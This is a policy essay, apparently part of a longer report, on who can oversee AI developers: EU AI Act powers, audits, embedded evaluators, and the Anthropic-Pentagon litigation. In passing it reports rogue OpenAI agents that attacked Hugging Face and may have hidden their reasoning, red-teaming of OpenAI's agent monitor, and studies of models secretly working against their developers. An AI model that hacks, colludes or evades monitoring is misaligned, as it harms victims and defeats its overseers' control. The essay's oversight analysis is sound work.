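Employees usually hold shares, so a delay that protects a hospital can cost them money. People who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were willing to risk some of that wealth, which suggests their concern was genuine. But a slowdown that applied to every developer would cost them less than one that applied only to their employer.

A developer can also replace most individual employees, particularly when it pays well and many people want to work there. The automation that worried the letter's signatories would make this easier. If models do more of the research, researchers' threats to walk out will have less force. People with the most serious doubts are also more likely to quit or never apply, so those who remain may be more comfortable with the risks than the public is.

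Even principled employees may care about different dangers from those that worry the public. The big letters of 2026 concerned automated AI research and military use. The complaints Blackburn listed from her constituents included chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves, fake recordings of musicians' voices, and higher electricity bills near data centers. Some employees do raise such problems, as the executive OpenAI fired in January had. But the public cannot choose or replace these employees, and few of them have much reason to risk their careers over problems that affect strangers, such as higher electricity bills.

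## What can regulators and outside evaluators inspect or stop?

An employee who reports a hidden danger needs someone outside the company to check the claim and act on it. California's emergency office can read such a report, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a model. The European Commission, however, can order a developer to withdraw a model from sale. A few independent researchers also now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

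An outsider who wants to oversee a developer needs some mix of these powers:

- requesting documents, which shows what the company wrote down;
- testing a model, which can reveal dangers the company missed or left out of its documents;
- observing work inside the company, for example by interviewing staff and following a model through its training;
- restricting a model or fining the company.

| | Documents | Testing | Observation | Restriction or fines |
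|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | By law | By law | Not among its listed powers over general-purpose models | By law |
| California and New York | The reports their laws require | No | No | Fines through the courts, but no power to halt a model |
| US and UK government institutes | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement, if at all | No |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | No |

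The only authority that can withdraw a model has to rely on documents and tests, and the outsiders who see the most cannot stop anything.

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. It could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026.

Suppose the office suspects that a model on sale in Europe would help criminals shut down a hospital's computers. Article 91 of the act lets the Commission require the developer's technical documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is obeying the rules. If that information is not enough, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model after consulting a board of the member states. It can appoint independent experts to do this, and it can demand access to the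 model, including its source code.

Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

The act's fines also apply to a developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers, even if its model turns out to be safe. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue, so a company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion.

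A scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, and a company that builds its own product on a model can file a complaint with the office against the model's developer. A hospital that fears an attack has no formal right to do either, though it can still write to the office.

These powers have gaps. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention placing inspectors in a developer's offices, so the AI Office could easily miss a problem that nobody had documented and no test revealed. Withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop a Californian company from using it internally. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market in August 2025 comply with the act.

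The office first used Article 91 on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent one set of binding requests to developers, asking about security, independent outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

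The EU's code of practice commits developers to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, but it allows exceptions, such as when a developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The EU's AI Office can use binding requests for information to check how often developers rely on these exceptions.

Virkkunen told dpa that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. To enforce that view, the Commission would have to go beyond asking questions and use Article 93.

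### Audits that a company cannot refuse

American states are starting to use private auditors. Illinois will require annual audits of frontier developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A developer can turn away a voluntary evaluator after a critical report, but it must still undergo a mandatory audit the next year. The weakness of annual audits is that a developer may release several models between them.

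Two California bills from 2025 took different approaches to AI auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models. Developers would have had a real incentive to volunteer, because certification gave them some protection against lawsuits over injuries. But a careless certificate could have left an injured person worse off than no certificate. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. It would have helped outsiders judge whether an auditor was trustworthy, but would not have required developers to hire one.

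Dario Amodei went further earlier in 2026. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that he wanted qualified third parties to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A government agency could then block or pull a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. This would give the United States a power like Europe's, but one that applies before a release instead of after it.

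### Testing by invitation

The federal government has instead relied on developers' consent. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) test their major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, jointly tested models from both companies that year. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons that a nonprofit does not have. But the agreements gave neither institute the power to delay a release.

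Private evaluators also depend on invitations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It examined whether AI agents working inside the companies could go rogue.

After the Hugging Face attack, the companies promised much more. In his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord covering internal controls, board committees and outside auditors. The signatories pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external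 auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It also lets each company decide how much the auditor sees. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* noted that it was still unclear who would fund the evaluators and whom they would report to.

Even a well-funded evaluator with full access cannot certify that a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that evaluators may learn little from test results about how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, says they become less accurate as systems become more complex. These limits are a good reason to let evaluators observe a company's work as well as test its models. In an interview,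 evaluators might learn that engineers ignored a warning, which they could not discover by testing the finished model.

### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) details the terms of the voluntary access METR had when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

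On 29 July 2026, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigation. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking benchmark had encouraged the behavior. The agreement left out how training had produced the behavior, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well OpenAI had investigated. METR could therefore explain what the agents had done, but not whether the people managing them had been careless.

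OpenAI first allowed METR two days and supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps in its draft reports, OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in total. By the last visit, the researchers had around 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' improvised message board.

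The extra time let the team correct mistakes. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was the name of an agent that had organized much of the others' work. If OpenAI had allowed only two days, METR would have published a less accurate report or none at all.

The day before METR agreed the terms with OpenAI, it described what a thorough investigation of this kind would require, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI gave METR some of the access it had said was needed.

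| What METR wanted for a thorough investigation | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | It could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board, and no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
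| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behavior | Outside the agreed questions |

Three people had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts. They could not read them all, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose copies had taken part in the attack. METR warned that Sol made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and might have lied without the team noticing. Using another developer's model would have removed part of this problem, though OpenAI might not have wanted a competitor's system to read its transcripts.

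OpenAI controlled much of what the public could read. METR had the right to describe the broad scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except for removals disclosed in the report.

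OpenAI published its own account on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR had not seen that account and did not check its claims.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for its "extremely restrictive terms" and asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has. The board investigates plane crashes in the United States, and airlines cannot choose what it asks. The criticism of the investigation's scope is fair, because the excluded subjects were the ones most likely to embarrass OpenAI's leaders. But the company kept providing more data when METR asked, and METR's report gave the public far more information about the agents than any American disclosure law required.

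### Desks at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement is more generous. On 15 October 2026 the company announced that six METR employees had its hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing what they cover.

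Most other evaluators will get less. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators see | Can they publish without approval? |
|---|---|---|
| First | What they need for a narrow investigation | No |
| Second | More information | Yes, subject to redactions they can challenge in public |
| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Yes, on similar terms |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. The public should trust a favorable review at the first level less than one at the third, because the company could have blocked an unfavorable review at the first level.

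An earlier METR project shows how much redactions can matter even when an evaluator reaches its own conclusions. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked there for over eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. That is around 140 working days, compared with at most 18 on the premises at OpenAI.

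METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. When METR included other developers' models in the main benchmark comparison, the estimated speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. Readers need the evidence to judge between such different numbers, but Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, as the report disclosed at the top.

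METR had the right to say that evidence was missing from its redacted report, which might otherwise have looked complete. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust.

METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic, its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. This is good evidence that an evaluator can work inside a company and still contradict it, although METR's disagreement did not require Anthropic to do anything.

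### OpenAI's narrower terms

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators can see some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because evaluators get access only for particular assessments, which is less than an employee has. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which did not promise employee-level access.

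Apollo's terms are the clearest. Six of its researchers will work at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo will publish two reports and include the questions it could not answer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even when that information is evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot request redactions merely because a finding is unfavorable.

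The rule on interviews could cause more trouble, because Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored a failed test, and no document recorded it, OpenAI could keep the allegation out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could still say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI from rumors and mistakes, but it limits the main advantage of being on site.

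OpenAI has also let outsiders test one of its defenses. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI can fix these before an agent exploits them, and it has good reason to. It would be a harder test of OpenAI's willingness to listen if outsiders concluded that it should delay releasing a profitable model.

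### Who picks and pays the evaluator?

Both companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR takes no payment from developers for these assessments, though OpenAI gave it free computing credits for the Hugging Face work, and METR used about $400,000 worth. The credits were useful only for the investigation, so they are a much weaker inducement than a fee, but they gave OpenAI some control over how much analysis METR could do.

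Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is harder to call independent. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to develop this kind of evaluation. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, and it knows how businesses use AI. But it could lose other work from Anthropic if it writes a harsh report. A group of evaluators warned in an open letter against embedding firms that have other significant business with the developer.

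Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the field has no settled funding system and no standards for access or reporting. A levy on developers could solve part of the problem if an independent body collected the money and assigned the evaluators. Developers would still pay, but they could not reward a friendly evaluator with another contract.

Even an unpaid evaluator depends on developers to invite it back. METR admitted that its worry about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions about the attack. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but a regulator with a legal right of access would not have had to weigh that risk.

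Employees may face pressure too. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, CNBC reported. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding assessors. Whichever side is right, evaluators learn little from interviewing an employee who fears being fired for talking. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to Reuters.

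Evaluators' findings can have legal consequences, even though they do not bind the companies directly. SB 53 penalizes a large developer that fails to follow its own frontier framework. If an evaluator reported that a model had crossed a threshold in that framework and the developer had skipped the required safeguards, the attorney general could use the report as evidence. A cautious company therefore has another reason to negotiate over redactions.

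### Secrets, rivals and attackers

Developers have serious reasons to limit what outsiders can see and publish. A description of a model's weak points could help a criminal, and details of its training could help a competitor. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work on research speed harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced his statement that the missing details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Faster competitors would increase the danger METR was worried about.

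That is a strong argument against publishing how Anthropic speeds up its research, but a weaker one for letting Anthropic alone decide which details to withhold, because the same redaction can protect the public, the company's profits and its reputation. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication. A person familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information they might consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks.

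Evaluators could give their unredacted reports to a government body that must keep them confidential, and that body could decide whether each redaction was necessary. This could settle many disputes over redactions without making the secrets public. The European Commission may already be able to get some of this material, since Article 91 covers any information it needs to assess a developer's compliance and the act requires it to protect trade secrets. The Commission would then have both an embedded evaluator's evidence and the legal power to restrict a model.

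## How do private developers differ from state institutions?

American law requires federal agencies to release many of their records on request and to defend their decisions in court, and it requires far less of private developers. Outsiders would therefore have some leverage over a government body that decided which of an evaluator's findings a developer could redact. But the state can also keep secrets that a company cannot, and it can be harder to get compensation for harm from the state than from a company.

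### Who answers to whom

| | A private AI developer | A US federal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the decision-makers? | Founders, trustees, a foundation's directors or other shareholders | The president, usually with the Senate's consent |
| Who must be heard? | Nobody outside the company | Anyone who comments on a proposed rule |
| Who may read the records? | Investors and regulators, as far as disclosure laws go | Anyone who asks, unless an exemption applies |
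| Who may challenge a decision? | Shareholders with enough stock, or people with a claim under some other law | Anyone whom the decision injures, if a court accepts their standing |
| Who may remove those responsible? | Mostly the people who selected them | The president, or Congress by impeachment |

Voters choose the heads of federal agencies only indirectly. Under Article II of the Constitution, the president nominates senior officials and the Senate confirms or rejects them, usually after a public hearing. Congress can let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint lower-ranking officers without Senate confirmation. Someone who dislikes the Commerce Department's policy on AI therefore has to vote for a different president or persuade a senator. That gives each person little influence, but about 155 million people voted in the 2024 presidential election, while at most twelve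 people decide who sits on Anthropic's board.

The president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at any time. Congress can also remove one if a majority of the House votes to impeach and two-thirds of the Senate votes to convict, but the Senate has never convicted one. In practice Congress relies more on its control of agencies' budgets and its power to make officials testify.

### Comments, panels and files

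The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 gives the public a right to be heard before an agency makes a binding rule. Under section 553, the agency must publish its proposal, let anyone submit "written data, views, or arguments", consider them, and explain the purpose of the final rule. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. By contrast, when OpenAI asked people about its Model Spec, it could have ignored every answer without giving a reason.

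Section 553 has large exceptions. It does not cover military and foreign affairs, government contracts or general statements of policy, and an agency can skip the process if it has good cause, such as an emergency.

An agency that sets up an advisory panel of outsiders must also follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. It has to file a charter, choose members whose views are "fairly balanced" and announce meetings in advance. It has to open the panel's papers and most of its meetings to the public. OpenAI had to do none of this for its council on well-being. The agency can still reject its panel's advice, as OpenAI could reject its council's. It can also avoid the act by consulting companies one at a time.

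Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone, American or not, can request an agency's records without giving a reason. The agency has 20 working days to decide, though many requests take longer. If it refuses, the requester can sue, and the agency must convince a judge that one of nine exemptions applies. The exemptions include classified information, trade secrets and officials' internal deliberations. The act does not apply to private companies, so OpenAI would not have to reply to someone who requested a model's test results.

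The Administrative Procedure Act lets people harmed by an agency's action challenge it in court. A judge can set aside a final decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", if it breaks the law or the Constitution, or if the agency didn't follow the required procedure. The plaintiff needs a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the agency caused and a court can remedy. For most people, this requirement is much easier to meet than owning $2 million of Anthropic's shares.

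### One dangerous model, two developers

Suppose that the Department of Energy, which runs large national laboratories, built a model as good at hacking as OpenAI's Astra and wanted to release it to American companies. Outsiders could intervene at these points:

| Stage | If a company built the model | If the department built it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Outsiders can lobby or protest | Congress can refuse the money |
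| Setting safeguards | The company may consult whom it likes | Anyone can comment, if the safeguards take the form of a general rule |
| Testing | Evaluators see what the company agrees to show them | Anyone can request the results, and the department's inspector general can investigate |
| Release | A court can intervene only under some other law, such as the law of public nuisance | A person who faces imminent harm can ask a court to review the decision |
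| After an attack | The victim can sue for negligence | The victim must first get past the government's immunity |

The formal channels in the department's column may be of little use to a hospital. Releasing a particular model would probably not count as making a rule, so the department could skip public comment. It could also classify the test results, and even if it didn't, it might release the model before answering a request for them.

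The hospital would also have trouble in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they feared that the government would intercept their calls. The Supreme Court rejected the case because the challengers could not show that the injury was "certainly impending". It also refused to count the money they had spent on protecting themselves as an injury. A hospital that fears an attack by unknown criminals on an unknown date could lose for the same reason.

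After an attack, the hospital would be better off if the developer were private, because it could sue for negligence and a jury might decide whether the safeguards were reasonable. The federal government is immune from lawsuits unless it agrees to them. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many claims over employees' carelessness, but not claims over decisions that involve policy discretion, even bad ones. Weighing a model's benefits against its dangers looks like such a decision.

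The government has already taken this sort of risk with hacking tools. The National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years before telling the company. Hackers obtained the agency's tool and published it in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry attack used the tool to spread around the world and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Officials from several agencies meet in private to decide which flaws to keep secret, and hospitals are not represented at those meetings. The British hospitals also could not have sued under the Tort Claims Act, because it excludes injuries suffered abroad.

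Inspectors general can investigate such failures from inside, and they report to both their agency and Congress. But the president can dismiss them. In January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 at once. A judge later ruled the removals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

### Why the Constitution does not bind a company

The Bill of Rights restrains governments. The First Amendment begins "Congress shall make no law", and the Fourteenth, which extends most of these limits to the states, uses the words "No State shall". Courts treat a private body as part of the government only in a few situations, such as when it does a job that traditionally only governments did or when the government compels its decision. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bind a nonprofit that ran public-access television channels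 in New York, even though the city had chosen it to run them.

A government agency that takes away someone's benefits usually has to give them notice and a hearing, but OpenAI can close a user's account under its own terms of service. A government researcher dismissed for warning the press about a danger to the public may be able to invoke the First Amendment, while a researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI has to rely on contracts and whistleblower laws, which have gaps.

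Companies are treated differently for good reason. If the First Amendment bound OpenAI, it might be unable to stop ChatGPT's users from generating legal but vicious material, and courts would end up supervising what its models write. Private organizations also need some freedom to refuse the government. The Constitution protects that freedom, which let Anthropic sue the Pentagon in 2026.

### The Pentagon demands unrestricted use of Claude

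American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for the Pentagon permitted offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the system could pick a target and launch a strike on its own.

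In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts what followed, mostly from facts that neither side disputed. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 emergency law, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

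Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic received formal notices under two laws on 4 March.

The government's argument was partly about democracy. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in a post that MeriTalk quoted that authority over the military belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Officials also feared that Claude might fail them during an operation. In a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had reportedly told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to the limits, which led Under Secretary Emil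 Michael to complain that the company wanted a role in approving military decisions.

Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its product. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets. He also argued that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI could combine scattered records about millions of people, so a promise to obey those laws gave Americans little protection. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

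Hegseth had a strong case against letting a supplier approve individual operations, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's founders. That argument does little to justify cutting a company off from every military contractor when the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier.

Anthropic's claim to speak for the public has limits too. The company chose its two prohibitions without a vote and could drop them the same way. The prohibition on mass surveillance covers only Americans, so it does not protect a person in Kenya.

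### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic had to sue twice because challenges under a 2018 law go to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), while its challenge under the older law belonged in an ordinary trial court. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

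| | Judge Lin in California | The D.C. Circuit's majority |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can be a supply chain risk? | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes, something like sabotage | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, since it had none beforehand | Yes, since it had prompt notice and could respond afterwards |
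| What happens to the measures? | Unlawful, including the order to all agencies and the ban on contractors' other business | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own work and its contractors' work for it |

Much of the conflict comes from the wording of the two laws. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority relied on the phrase "otherwise manipulate" in the 2018 law. In the judges' view, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but thought intentions irrelevant, since a soldier whose software refuses an order in battle is in the same danger whatever the reason.

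Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think Congress meant supply chain risk to include a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Frazier (2026) also objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about. If the majority is right, almost any supplier that builds limits into its software could qualify as a risk.

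The courts also looked at different facts. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude had refused some tasks for government users. Lin examined one of these cases. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. She found that the limits on the Pentagon's use existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software, see what the Pentagon did with Claude, or change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. A future version could contain new refusals, but the Pentagon tests each version before using it.

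Her evidence on motive is hard to dismiss. The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, which Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

Both rulings may still be overturned. The government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit (Anthropic, *Brief of Petitioner*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and on 18 November the government urged them to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expected a rehearing because the court had reversed three major rulings since 2018 that had favored the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s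 Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but may use it elsewhere, and other federal agencies may still use it.

### What outsiders gained from the fight

The lawsuits gave many outsiders a chance to be heard. Anthropic counted 15 briefs from outside groups in its petition for a rehearing, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. They came from civil liberties groups, retired officers, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google, among others. A fellow at a think tank close to Trump supported the Pentagon. But the court turned away a one-page brief from a man named James Lakner, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

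None of these people could have brought the case, but Anthropic could because it stood to lose billions of dollars in revenue. An American who feared that the Pentagon would use Claude for surveillance would have faced the same obstacle as the plaintiffs in *Clapper*. The public's interest in privacy therefore came before the court only because it happened to coincide with a company's commercial interest. The developers that signed agreements with the Pentagon in May had no reason to sue, whatever those agreements allow.

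The case also made public roughly three months of emails between Amodei and Michael, because an agency has to show a court the record on which it based its decision. SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to reveal any of them. This is the best evidence in the dispute that state institutions are more open than companies, although the emails came out only because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars sued.

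### What a state can hide

Most of the rules on classified information come from a presidential executive order, not an act of Congress. Officials may classify a document if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The order forbids them to classify documents to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but the public cannot easily check whether they comply because it cannot see the documents. When somebody sues for classified records, judges can inspect them in private, but they usually defer to the government's experts.

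A private company can ask a court to keep its trade secrets confidential, but it cannot withhold evidence altogether on national security grounds, as the US government sometimes can. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The government refused to produce its accident report, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and revealed little about the equipment. A government agency that ran an AI laboratory could conceal a failed safety test in the same way.

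The exemption for trade secrets lets the government withhold companies' confidential information as well as its own. A 2019 Supreme Court decision made this exemption easier to use, because the government no longer has to show that releasing the information would cause a company substantial competitive harm. A regulator that has all of a developer's test results can therefore refuse to show them to a hospital.

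Emergencies let officials act before they explain their decisions. The 2018 law behind the Pentagon's ban normally requires an agency to notify the supplier before it decides, but the agency head can delay the notice for an "urgent national security interest", and Hegseth did. Officials can also use emergency powers to promote safety. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests of their most powerful models to the government. The public did not get those reports, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

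An agency can also come to share the views of the industry it regulates, which economists call regulatory capture. The Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei has suggested as a model for regulating AI, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The agency then grounded the plane, days after China did. AI regulators would depend at least as much on the companies they supervise, since those companies employ most of the people who understand the largest models.

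States are therefore more open than private developers about ordinary civilian decisions, but often not about military ones. Dangerous hacking capabilities are mainly a military matter, so a government laboratory that built Astra might never have told the public about it.

### China's developers and the party

China has many of the same procedures on paper. Its citizens can request government records and sue government agencies, and regulators publish draft rules for comment. In April 2023, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for generative AI. The final version, published three months later, was less strict on developers and exempted models not yet offered to the public. The consultation evidently led to changes that benefited at least the companies.

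But Chinese voters cannot replace the country's leaders, and the courts answer to the Communist Party. Information and hearings give people less influence when nobody outside the party can remove an official who ignores them.

The leading Chinese developers are mostly private companies, and the party and state influence them through several channels:

- Permission to operate. A company must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering many kinds of AI service to the public, and the output has to respect "core socialist values".
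- Party organizations. The party's constitution calls for a branch wherever at least three members work, and company law requires firms to accommodate it.
- Small shareholdings with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and a major AI developer, and appointed one of its three directors.
- Investment. Funds belonging to city governments own stakes in Zhipu, which makes the GLM models.
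- Duties to the security services. A 2017 law requires organizations to assist with state intelligence work.

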